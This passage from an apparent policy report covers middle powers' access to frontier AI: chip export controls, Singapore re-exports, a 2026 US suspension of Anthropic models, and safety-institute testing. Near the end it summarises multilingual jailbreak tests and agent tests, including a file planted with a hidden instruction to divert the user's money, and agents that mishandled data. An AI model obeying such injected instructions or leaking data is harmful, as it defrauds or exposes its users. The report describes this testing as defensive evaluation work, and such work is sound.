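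There is also disagreement about whether chips sent to the Gulf leave fewer for American data centres. They do if memory and packaging limit the supply of accelerators. If American sites are waiting for electricity instead, Gulf sites let developers use chips that would otherwise sit unused. Both shortages have occurred at different times and places, so neither side can settle the question in general.

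Washington has been inconsistent about how dangerous chip exports are. In January 2026 it reopened a route for selling Nvidia's H200 to China while Congress was discussing limits on remote access. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) regards this as mixed signals. It is hard to argue that an H200 in Abu Dhabi threatens the United States if a licensed customer in Shanghai can have one, though the argument still works for Blackwell and Rubin chips.

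### Invoices and servers in Singapore

Customers with billing addresses in Singapore accounted for 18 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025, but shipments to Singapore made up less than 2 per cent. Multinational companies often run their purchasing for Asia, or the world, from an office in Singapore because of the country's banks, tax rules and commercial courts. The office pays the invoice, and the servers go straight from a factory in Taiwan or elsewhere to a data centre in another country.

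This makes the revenue figure a poor measure of smuggling, but the same arrangement can hide smuggling. A buyer in Singapore can tell a supplier that servers are for one customer and send them to another. In February 2025 prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to suppliers about who would use servers worth about $390 million. The servers may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. The government said that Dell and Supermicro had supplied them to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia.

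Singapore enforces United Nations sanctions and its own list of controlled goods, but it has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral controls. Charging the men with fraud let it prosecute deception of a supplier without making an American rule part of its own law. Singapore Customs makes a similar distinction in its guidance, which tells businesses to take account of other countries' export controls and not to use their association with Singapore to get around them.

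Policing re-exports helps Singapore keep the trust of suppliers and of the US government, which many of its data centres and trading companies depend on. It also risks annoying China, Singapore's largest trading partner, and pushing honest business to a less strict port. Enforcement is also limited because many of the relevant shipments never pass through Singapore, so customs officers there cannot open them and investigators have to work from invoices and bank records.

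Singapore's efforts did not keep it off the November list. Chinese-owned operators there, such as GDS, have the most to lose, because a 50-megawatt site can run far more than the 300 Blackwell chips that trigger the new limit. The Star's *High-stakes chip war* (2026) warned in June that stricter enforcement would affect Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, which all want to be the region's data-centre hub. The November rule covers all three, so it at least does not put Singapore at a disadvantage to the other two.

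*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal at Nvidia involving its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and chips reaching China. Lawmakers have examined Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of chips being diverted.

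Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang maintained Nvidia had complied with export controls. Huang blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). But the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, warned of a possible cover-up, and Warren called the matter a huge national security scandal.

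His admission adds little to outside estimates of the scale of smuggling, but Nvidia can no longer tell Congress that there is no problem. Singapore will probably face more requests for records and inspections as a result. It could ask for something in return, such as removal from the list, because American investigators need evidence that only Singapore's police and courts can compel companies to hand over.

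### Does hosting compute give leverage?

The argument that hosting data centres gives the UAE leverage is that they cannot be moved. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described how this could favour countries that host mines and oil wells. A government offers generous terms to attract a foreign company, but once the company has invested, the government can raise taxes or demand a share. Scholars call this the obsolescing bargain. The UAE could in principle do the same to OpenAI and Oracle by threatening to cut the power or change the rules.

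A host country has less leverage over the foreign owner of a data centre than over the owner of a mine, because an AI developer can move much of its work to another site over the network, while a mining company cannot move the deposit. The accelerators are a large part of a data centre's cost and lose value within a few years, so the host soon needs the owner to bring new ones. Each new generation also needs American permission, and without it the host is left with a large building of little use.

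The demand model from earlier in the report gives a rough idea of the imbalance. OpenAI plans about 9 gigawatts at its American Stargate sites and 1 gigawatt in the UAE. If it lost the UAE site, a tenth of the total, its computing would cost about 3 per cent more if switching is easy (*s* = 5) and 11 per cent more if it is hard (*s* = 2). If the UAE lost all accelerators except Huawei's, which make up 6 per cent of world supply, its computing would cost twice as much if switching is easy and 17 times as much if it is hard. The estimates for the UAE are optimistic because Huawei has few chips to spare.

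The model leaves out timing, which slightly favours the host. OpenAI could not replace a gigawatt overnight, and customers would notice the loss at once, whereas the UAE's installed chips would keep running if the US revoked a licence. But the UAE might be able to use this advantage only once. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, gives the same warning about leverage from low-cost energy and other scarce resources.

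The UAE's leverage was therefore greatest before construction began, when it could offer money, land and quick power connections to companies that were short of them. Chatham House sees the UAE's alignment with the United States as a choice made from strength, because Abu Dhabi won access to advanced models and a place in the American data-centre industry. That is a fair description of 2025, but Chatham House also warns that junior partners have little room for manoeuvre if the superpower's priorities change. Washington will have a convenient opportunity to change them when an approval expires in April 2027.

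The UAE won access and a stake in the business. The published terms cover chips, investment and China, and none gives the Emirati government a say in how OpenAI trains or tests the models that will run in Abu Dhabi. Owning the servers might have given it more control, but the July rule pushes the one Emirati company that owns many of them to become American.

Singapore has less to offer as a host, since it has little electricity to spare and the November rule exempts the American companies it would most want to influence. It has not stopped Washington from writing rules about what happens in its data centres. Its government can try to change the rules through diplomacy or by sending BIS a public comment, which anyone may do until 19 January 2027.

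## Access to frontier models

A data centre in Abu Dhabi would keep its accelerators if Washington revoked the licence for them. But people who use a model over the internet lose access when the developer switches it off, because it runs on the developer's servers. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic do this within hours.

### The cut-off of June 2026

In April, Anthropic began giving selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it kept from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. About 50 organisations joined the programme, Project Glasswing, to fix weaknesses in important software before attackers found them. By 2 June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

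Ten days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was on general release with safeguards against use for hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and far fewer users. The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, because US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner within the country as an export. Audrey Tang (2026), Taiwan's former digital minister, argues that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could hardly have proved it was complying.

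The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find, and that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases. *The Battle over Access to Artificial Intelligence* (Lorber, 2026) notes that no federal law explicitly covers such restrictions. Officials relied on export controls and other executive powers. A presidential order that month had also created a government review of frontier models before release.

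On 26 June OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, after telling the government about their participation. OpenAI said the government had requested the limited release. There were 20 partners, according to a Bloomberg report cited by the technology site The Stack.

At about the same time, the government let American operators of critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. The approval also covered their foreign staff and Anthropic's, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic gets US approval to bring back Claude Mythos 5*. On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had agreed in exchange to look for security risks, fix them and cooperate with the government, DW reported. The Commerce Department can still withdraw access when it sees fit, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on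 notice* (2026).

### Who had access and who asked for it

Of the five states, only the Netherlands appears to have had organisations in Project Glasswing. The Financial Times article *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* names fourteen of the countries in the June expansion, citing a person familiar with the matter. The other four states are not among the fourteen, though one of them could be among the countries the article does not name. Anthropic said the order affected only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so Dutch participants may have kept access to the older Mythos Preview throughout.

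Israel asked for Mythos and failed to get it. In May, three months after Israel and the United States went to war with Iran together, Israel's cyber-defence chief, Yossi Karadi, was in Washington seeking models like it to scan government networks. "I haven't succeeded in it now," Karadi said, according to Nextgov's *Iran's hackers are coordinating more closely, Israel's top cyberdefense official says* (2026). He argued that an attacker needs a new tool to work only once, in one place, while a defender has to use it everywhere all the time.

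Singapore's government had no access to Mythos either and knew of no local bank that did, according to Tech Wire Asia. On 12 June, the day of the American order, Singapore's technology regulator signed an agreement with Microsoft to look for ways to get frontier models for safety testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (2026).

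In July a member of parliament, Kenneth Tiong, asked what lag behind the frontier Singapore could accept. The digital ministry gave no figure in its reply (MDDI, 2026). It said that frontier models matter for a small share of uses, such as advanced research and cybersecurity, that capable models already exist for the rest, and that Singapore would keep partnerships with several providers.

Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted partners should help set such controls instead of having them imposed on them. Hosting data centres gave the Emirates no protection, because the order applied according to users' nationality, regardless of where the servers were. The Taiwanese commentator iamhlb similarly complained in *當 Fable 一夜被關掉* that Taiwan lost Fable overnight like everyone else and will have no part in drawing up the list next time.

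There is no public sign that the Dutch or Taiwanese government tried to trade lithography machines or chips for access. Withholding them would have had little effect in the 18 days the controls lasted. If TSMC had stopped all shipments for the whole period, American developers would have missed about 5 per cent of a year's new accelerators and kept all the ones they already had. Fable's users, by contrast, lost the entire product on the first evening.

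The suppliers were also cooperating with Washington in other ways. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica that month, and the EU and several European governments did so while the restrictions were still in force. That would have been a natural time to ask for guaranteed access. But the episode is weak evidence about a longer ban, because the missing chips would matter far more after a year.

### The speed of progress and the frontier premium

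How much a country loses when it is cut off from frontier models depends on what else it can use. In October 2026, Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment built a framework for middle powers to address this question. It describes four scenarios that differ in the speed of progress at the frontier and in the "frontier premium", meaning how much better the best models are than open-source models and other cheap substitutes.

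| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

In the Chokepoint World scenario, one company or a small group builds systems that others cannot easily copy. More computing power dramatically improves models, and developers learn to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. US export controls help keep China behind in chips, so the gap between American and Chinese models grows. The US government then has both the means and the motive to ration the best models. Allies may lobby for access for their government agencies, but the public gets much less access.

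In Tiered Access, the best models are just as hard to replace, but they improve more slowly, so governments have time to negotiate who gets which version. In Transform or Die, anyone can obtain a model close to the best, but models improve so quickly that economies must reorganise around them or fall behind. Adopt for Advantage is the mildest scenario, where good models are cheap, change is gradual, and countries gain by using the models sooner than their competitors.

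Winter-Levy and colleagues caution that the variables are linked, since progress that depends on enormous computing power can be fast and also favour the leader. There is a further link. If the alternatives trail the frontier by *g* months, and the frontier gains *v* units of ability a month, then

premium ≈ v × g

A three-month lag is worth twice as much when progress is twice as fast, so short lags do not guarantee a small premium.

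### How far behind the alternatives are

The best alternative to a closed American model is an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, December 2026) calculates from benchmark scores that the strongest, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December. The strongest American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In cybersecurity, open-weight models were six to seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

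A country that lost access to every closed American model could expect to fall about three months behind, or six if it refused to use Chinese models. The real gap is wider, because public comparisons leave out models that developers keep for themselves or share with only a few partners. At the current pace of progress, the situation looks most like Transform or Die for ordinary office work and software, and closer to Chokepoint World for hacking and cyber-defence.

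The cybersecurity gap may not protect anyone for long. On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months (between December 2026 and June 2027) and could release them without safeguards. Defenders in Israel or Singapore who rely on open weights would then have roughly the same tools as ordinary criminals, but would still be behind any hostile state with better ones.

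Nobody can take back a copy of a model's open weights, so a copy protects a state against losing access to that model, though the developer may decide not to release the next version. Running the weights also requires hardware. Kimi K3, the July predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to iamhlb. At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes, the memory of about 16 Blackwell accelerators. A ministry could afford that, but serving a whole economy takes many thousands of accelerators, and the United States requires licenses to export them to two of the five states.

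Taiwan has a particular difficulty because the best open-weight models it could fall back on are Chinese. In early 2025 its government told agencies not to use services from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Running downloaded weights on Taiwanese servers avoids sending data to China, but it does not remove any political slant or hidden weakness the developer trained into the model.

### National models

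All five states have national language models, but none of these models is near the frontier. The UAE has gone furthest with Falcon, developed by a state research institute in Abu Dhabi. Falcon's largest 2023 version was for a time among the strongest open-weight models. Singapore has SEA-LION, and Israel's Dicta project builds Hebrew models. Vainer, an Israeli blogger, cites the Hebrew models as one of the reasons not to panic about the June order.

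Taiwan's TAIDE programme adapts foreign open-weight models to traditional Chinese and Taiwanese usage. The government has also collected texts from more than 200 agencies for training such models, according to MODA's *Taiwan Sovereign AI Training Corpus Goes Online!*. In the Netherlands, public research bodies began work on a Dutch model, GPT-NL, with €13.5 million of government money. At its spending rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would spend that much on compute in less than four hours.

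These models handle languages that American developers neglect and data that a ministry would not send abroad, and they give local engineers practice. They were not meant to replace Claude or GPT. Several start from an American, French or Chinese open-weight model, so they reduce a state's dependence on a foreign company's servers more than its dependence on foreign research.

### Where each state would stand

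The table gives a rough judgement of how each of the five would fare in the four worlds.

| State | Adopt for Advantage | Transform or Die | Tiered Access | Chokepoint World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Strong: many software firms ready to use AI | Mixed: agile firms, but chip-design jobs at risk | Good claim through security ties, though these had not won it Mythos by May | Exposed: its engineers work for American companies |
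| Singapore | Strong: capable state, early adopter | Strong, if it can run enough models abroad | Weak claim: pays well but supplies nothing scarce | Weakest of the five |
| Taiwan | Comfortable: steady chip orders | Booming chip sales, little power to run models at home | Good claim through TSMC, but no formal status | Most leverage, and most to lose in a crisis |
| Netherlands | Comfortable: strong universities and industry | Slowed by its congested grid | Best placed: already in the June expansion | Leverage through ASML, which Washington also controls |
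| United Arab Emirates | Modest: cheap power counts for less | Strong, if American chips keep coming | Buys a place with capital and sites | Hosts the best models but may not get to use them |

The most valuable asset changes from column to column. Taiwan and the Netherlands gain most from their industries when the premium is large, because the United States has more to offer them and more reason to protect the supply of chips. Singapore, by contrast, does well wherever good models are cheap but has almost nothing to trade where they are expensive.

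### Chatham House's four pathways

A Chatham House paper published in February describes four routes to "sovereign AI", which it defines as enough control over the technology to serve national interests.

The first pathway is to specialise, as the Netherlands and Taiwan have done. A state should audit its supply chains, concentrate investment in one or two areas, block foreign purchases of strategic companies, and trade what it makes for guaranteed long-term access to models. This is the only pathway that still offers much in Chokepoint World, and Winter-Levy and colleagues also consider a supply-chain chokepoint valuable in almost every future. The advice is easier to follow for a country that already has a chokepoint. Building one can take decades (TSMC was founded in 1987), and nobody can be sure which component will be scarce in the 2030s.

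Alignment means committing to one superpower in return for preferential treatment, as the UAE has done. Chatham House recommends a written agreement that covers access guarantees and the conditions for suspending them. Lorber, writing for the Israeli think tank INSS, wants something similar for Israel, with access to models built into its security relationship with Washington. Such a deal would be most useful in Tiered Access, where countries can negotiate their places on the list. It would be less useful in Chokepoint World, because the United States would almost certainly keep the right to suspend access for national security, the reason it gave in June.

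Sharing means pooling money, rules and purchasing power with other states, as the EU does. This makes each member harder to isolate, but the group would still need something to bargain with or its own model.

Chatham House recommends that Singapore and Japan hedge by mixing suppliers. A government would insist on systems that can switch between models, set money aside for emergencies, agree terms with substitute suppliers in advance, and build its own capacity only where essential, such as in defence. Chatham House admits that this takes skill and may make every supplier suspicious.

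Using several suppliers gives a country little protection if one government can restrict them all. IMDA's *Singapore deepens AI ecosystem with global collaborators to accelerate real-world deployment* describes partnerships announced in May with OpenAI, Nvidia and Google, all of which are American. Suppose each of three suppliers has a 10 per cent chance of cutting a country off in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.1 per cent. If one government decides for all of them, it is 10 per cent. The second figure is closer to the truth, since the White House restricted both Anthropic and OpenAI within two weeks in June. To hedge against such restrictions, a country needs downloaded weights or a supplier outside the United States. This works well when frontier models have a small advantage over those alternatives and poorly when the advantage is large.

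### The case for adoption

In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers should stop trying to build frontier models and compete to use them in their governments and economies. In the version from the Foundation for American Innovation, they reason that middle powers, unlike poorer states, have something to transform with AI and, unlike great powers, need not spend money on a race they could not win.

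Simple arithmetic supports this as long as the premium is small. Suppose the best model saves each user ten hours a month and a slightly older one saves nine. A country where half of workers use the older model gains 4.5 hours per worker, compared with 2.5 in a country where a quarter use the best one. The first country stays ahead as long as the older model saves more than five hours. Adoption is therefore the best advice in both worlds with a small premium, and Singapore is following it with nine national AI missions in fields such as manufacturing, health and finance (Galvez, 2026, *Singapore refreshes AI strategy to support industrial-scale deployment*).

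The argument is weaker for security, because averages don't help a government whose networks have one flaw that a better model would have found. It is also weaker if access is unreliable, because a country that has reorganized its hospitals and tax offices around a foreign model has more to lose from an order like the one in June.

Forethought, a research group, argues instead that heavy use protects a country because AI companies would lose money by cutting off customers. But the US government, not an AI company, ordered the cutoff in June. Anthropic objected that the order would recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, but complied the same day. The number of customers may have helped shorten the ban, though nobody outside the talks can know.

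The economist Cristina Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, attacks Leicht's later proposal that Europe combine its industrial strength with American frontier models, because she expects it to deepen American companies' hold on Europe. Her objection is strongest when the premium is large, since leaving is hardest then. When open-weight models are nearly as good, a factory with well-organised data can change model without starting again, so early adoption need not tie it to one supplier.

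Adoption and specialisation can go together. Leicht earlier advised middle powers to control a bottleneck and use it to bargain for access, naming the Netherlands and Taiwan for their role in the chip supply chain and Israel and Singapore for their valuable data. Leicht also warned that the terms of such deals would get worse as AI became more important. Reed recounts that Leicht has since gone further and called for allied democracies to build their own frontier models together.

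The warning about terms fits the experience of the Netherlands and Taiwan. Washington has asked both for concessions several times since 2019, on machine exports, factories and tariffs, and the published terms of those deals guarantee neither country access to models. Each new request is a chance to ask for guaranteed access, preferably with a notice period before any cut-off. Ninety days' notice would be about as long as the best open-weight models currently lag behind the frontier, and would give users enough time to move most work to a substitute.

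## Testing bodies and domestic rules for AI models

Notice before a cut-off would protect a country's use of foreign models but give it no influence over how developers build them. A country without a frontier developer can seek that influence by testing models or by passing laws that apply to them. Singapore has concentrated on testing. The Netherlands is the only one of the five states where the law requires developers to test their most powerful models, and that law comes from the European Union.

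### How testing can give a small state influence

A safety institute is a state-backed body that tests AI models and studies their risks. In a typical test, its staff send a model hundreds or thousands of requests, such as requests for help with a crime, and measure how often the answers are harmful. The institute has to decide which harms to include, which languages to use and what counts as a harmful answer. If other institutes copy those decisions and buyers ask developers for results on the same test, a method written in a small country can affect models built elsewhere. Adoption is voluntary, so the method has to be good enough that others choose it.

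Testing takes little electricity, but it requires skilled people and permission to use the models. Skilled people are expensive, though a test does not need many. One joint test in ten languages involved 46 contributors from nine institutes.

Anyone can test an open-weight model, and an institute can pay to use most closed models like any other customer. But only the developer can provide a closed model before its release, or a copy without safeguards. Testers need such a copy to find out what the model could do for someone who got around the safeguards.

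### Singapore's institute

In 2024 Singapore designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI Safety Institute. The centre runs on a S$50 million grant (about US$39 million) that began in October 2022. The grant also pays for research on other "trust technologies", so the institute gets only part of it. By comparison, Britain gave the forerunner of its institute £100 million in 2023. Singapore's institute may get more money. The government has promised over S$1 billion for public AI research through 2030, with responsible AI among the priorities, according to The Nation Thailand's *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research* (2026).

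The institute cannot compel a developer to do anything. Its main assets are its methods and the software that applies them. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation maintains a framework for checking AI systems against international principles, as Heijmans and colleagues describe. It also maintains Project Moonshot, a free toolkit that runs standard tests and helps "red teams", who deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Inspect, a British toolkit that other governments can also use, is a strong competitor to Moonshot.

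### What the joint tests found

Safety institutes in several countries formed an international network in November 2024 and began testing models together. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first exercise, a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1. Singapore led the second exercise, which covered languages, and half of the third, which covered AI agents.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise. The testers put the same requests to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The full set had 699 requests per language, but the institutes translated only part of it for some languages. The requests covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks.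 Singapore ran the tests using Moonshot. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language checked its judgements.

On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1 per cent of the time and the other 73.7 per cent. Results in other languages were generally a little worse than in English, by up to about 10 to 15 per cent. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model responded acceptably only about half the time. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in their best other language.

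The automated judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers, 15 per cent of the Telugu ones and 10.6 per cent of the Mandarin ones. Usually, the tested model had opened with a warning and then given the harmful information anyway. For example, when a user asked about running a DNA test on a named man's hair, the model explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a lawyer, an answer the judge accepted and the human reviewer did not. These error rates are about as large as the differences between languages, so a test that relied on the automated judge alone could miss those differences.

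Translation also caused problems. The Canadian institute pointed out that a request involving T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, meant to test respect for copyright, was invalid in Canada, where the poem has been out of copyright since 2016.

The exercise improved testing methods more than the safety of frontier models. The testers mostly ran the tests once in each language, with few reviewers, on models that are now well behind the frontier. They also kept each model's results anonymous, which probably made cooperation easier but put no public pressure on either developer to fix anything.

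*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of AI agents. Britain led the part on cybersecurity. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, again using Moonshot, with 158 tasks in nine languages. Some tasks were plainly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests with a trap in them, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to someone else, or a batch of tweets to post that included a password.

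An agent failed if it either obeyed the hidden instruction or refused the harmless request. Without the second condition, an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation. The exercise used two automated judges instead of one because of a lesson from the language test.

Singapore and South Korea have also tested three models on 12 routine tasks in areas such as office work and customer service (Singapore AISI, *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks*). Some agents did the job correctly but mishandled data, which a company that checked only the finished work would have missed.

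### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore also tries to influence what safety researchers work on. On 26 April 2025 it brought together more than 100 people from universities, companies and governments, according to Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). They came from 11 countries, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, and included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Tsinghua University in Beijing. The resulting document sorts research problems into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are in use.

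A second edition, Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), followed in July, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its priorities include secure testing facilities and ways to assess the risk of losing control of an AI system. It also focuses more than the first edition on autonomous agents and on how society could withstand the harm that AI causes.

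American and Chinese researchers can agree on such a list partly because it commits no government or company to fund the research or act on the results. But a shared list of questions may help later, because governments that want to verify an agreement will need methods that scientists on both sides already accept. This happened with nuclear testing. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, a group of scientists from both Cold War blocs and neutral countries began working out how to detect underground explosions. Their methods became part of the monitoring system for the 1996 test-ban treaty.

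### The network loses the word "safety"

The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, Israel, Taiwan and the UAE are not members. The Netherlands takes part only through the EU. France is an EU member state with its own seat, so EU membership would not in itself rule out a Dutch one.

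The United States was the network's first chair, but its priorities changed when President Trump returned to office. In June 2025 the administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Britain had already renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that February, during the Munich Security Conference. Heijmans and colleagues think the timing suggests that Britain wanted to avoid offending Washington, where officials associated "safety" with policing speech.

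In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The official reason was a renewed focus on the science of testing.

The United States has stayed in the network but is not among the participants listed for the second and third joint exercises. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, and its parent agency, NIST (2026), said CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. The network finished its first guide to good testing practice in July 2026. The guide builds on existing publications, most notably one from NIST, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*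 (2026). The United States is therefore doing much to shape the common method.

Singapore contributed a paper that month on how to test a complete AI system, such as a customer-service assistant, instead of only the model inside it. The subject suits a country that uses many AI products and builds few models. The network's new focus on measurement also suits Singapore's work on languages and data leaks, which is as much about measurement as safety. But a network with that focus is less likely to agree on which test results should stop a company from releasing a model.

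### What the five states' rules require

Schwab and colleagues examined the laws, draft laws, official guidance and strategies of 20 middle-power jurisdictions in June and July 2026. They counted individual provisions on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing, prohibitions, and reporting serious incidents. When a completed search found no provision, they recorded that as a finding. They left out defence and national security.

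Researchers found 382 provisions, of which 85, or 22 per cent, are in binding law. The EU and Brazil account for more than half of these. Of the 136 provisions on testing, only six are binding. Ninety provide for organisations to assess themselves, while thirty allow for an independent tester.

The paper's abstract concludes that only the EU legally requires model developers to test their models, but its detailed discussion counts a South Korean law as a second such requirement. Israel, Singapore, Taiwan and the UAE have no such law.

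| State | Binding rules on general-purpose AI | Rules on testing | Reporting serious incidents | Testing body recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | None | Guidance only | Guidance, mainly for financial firms and other users of AI | None |
| Singapore | Three laws, two of them limited to one sector | Published methods, voluntary | A recommendation, with no threshold set | AI Safety Institute |
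| Taiwan | Two laws, each limited to one sector | None, according to the detailed discussion | None | None |
| Netherlands | EU law | Binding on developers of the most powerful models | Binding on the same developers | EU AI Office |
| United Arab Emirates | Two provisions, in a Dubai financial zone | Mostly guidance, much of it for banks | None | None |

The number of provisions is a poor measure of their force. The Emirates have 32, more than Singapore's 27 and Israel's 8, but only two are binding, both of them data-protection rules in the Dubai International Financial Centre. Rules that are not law can still be risky to ignore. The UAE's central bank issues non-binding guidance telling banks to have outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers each year, and a bank that ignored it would risk its licence.

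Israel also relies on existing regulators. Its anti-money-laundering authority, for example, tells financial firms to report suspicions that arise from the use of generative AI or deepfakes. A rule like this takes effect quickly because the firms already answer to the authority, but it does not apply to the company that built the model.

Singapore has published many testing methods but does not require anyone to use them. Its only firm promise, made in its 2023 national strategy, is that the government itself will test frontier models. The government needs developers' cooperation to do this, which helps explain why it agreed with Microsoft in June to look for ways to get models for testing.

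The UAE has powerful institutions but no dedicated testing body. Schwab and colleagues found 31 bodies created specifically for AI, only four of which have enforcement powers. Two are Emirati, one is the EU AI Office, and the fourth has only been proposed, in a Kenyan bill. Sheikh Tahnoun, who controls the AI company G42, also chairs one of the Emirati bodies, the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council. The council would therefore have trouble convincing foreigners that it judges Emirati systems impartially.

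The mapping records only bodies that the legal texts name, so it misses the centre for evaluating AI products that Taiwan's digital ministry opened in 2023. Taiwan also has a framework that assigns ministries to classify AI risks, including the risk that AI helps with chemical and biological weapons. But it has no seat in the international network through which it could propose its methods to others.

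### Could Singapore broker between rivals?

*Brokerage in the Black Box* gives a more ambitious account of what a middle power could gain from testing. Its argument starts from how hard it is to explain what a large model does. Developers can approximate the model with a simpler one or estimate which inputs mattered most, but different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same answer. Companies and governments also have commercial and military reasons to keep their models secret.

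The paper concludes that regulators will have to judge the process around a model, using audits, certificates and testing records. It compares this to medicine, where regulators approve drugs through staged trials without fully understanding how the drugs work. Rival powers that cannot check each other's claims might then accept certificates from a country with ties to both. Such a country could also delay its own commitments, side with different powers on different issues, and translate between their rules.

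The comparison with medicine leaves out that drug companies submit to trials because they cannot sell a drug without the regulator's approval. A broker has no approval to withhold, so it depends on others choosing to cooperate, and their reasons to do so are weak for now.

Developers can refuse to give testers access to their models. Even the British institute, probably the strongest of its kind, tests only the models that companies choose to submit. In research that Schwab and colleagues cite, independent testers say their access is inconsistent and often lasts days instead of weeks.

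A certificate is much less valuable when testers have limited access to the model. Suppose Washington thinks there is an even chance that a Chinese developer has broken a promise about its model. If a test catches nine in ten breaches and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers that chance to 9 per cent. If poor access means the test catches only one in five, a clean result lowers it to 44 per cent, which would hardly change anyone's policy.

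Singapore can test most of China's best models without permission because they are open-weight, while the best American models are closed. A broker might therefore be able to check more of China's released models than of the United States'. It could not check either country's unreleased models, which may matter most.

Neither the United States nor China has asked for a broker. The United States skipped two of the network's joint tests, and China is outside the network. When the two governments have wanted a settlement, as over Nexperia, they have negotiated directly. Demand for a broker comes mostly from researchers. In 2026, for example, Singapore AISI ran a red-teaming challenge with participants from 14 countries, and its partner institutes included the Chinese organisation Concordia AI, according to IMDA (2026). Such contacts could become useful if a serious accident made both governments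 want outside checks, but they do not show that either government wants such checks now.

A broker also needs both sides to trust it, and both have reason to doubt Singapore. Its institute belongs to a network of mostly American allies, and its government relies on OpenAI, Google and Nvidia as partners. The US government has just put Singapore on a list of places from which it fears chips will reach China.

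Singapore can partly answer this objection by publishing its methods. During the language exercise, Japan and Australia ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests themselves to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results. Anyone who doubts Singapore's results can rerun its tests on an open-weight model. But nobody else can repeat a test that a developer allowed only one institute to run, so trust in the tester matters most for closed models, where Singapore has the least access.

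Singapore may therefore be more a potential broker than a current one. Its achievements so far are more modest. It has led tests that larger countries joined, and two of them ran on its software.

### How far EU rules reach

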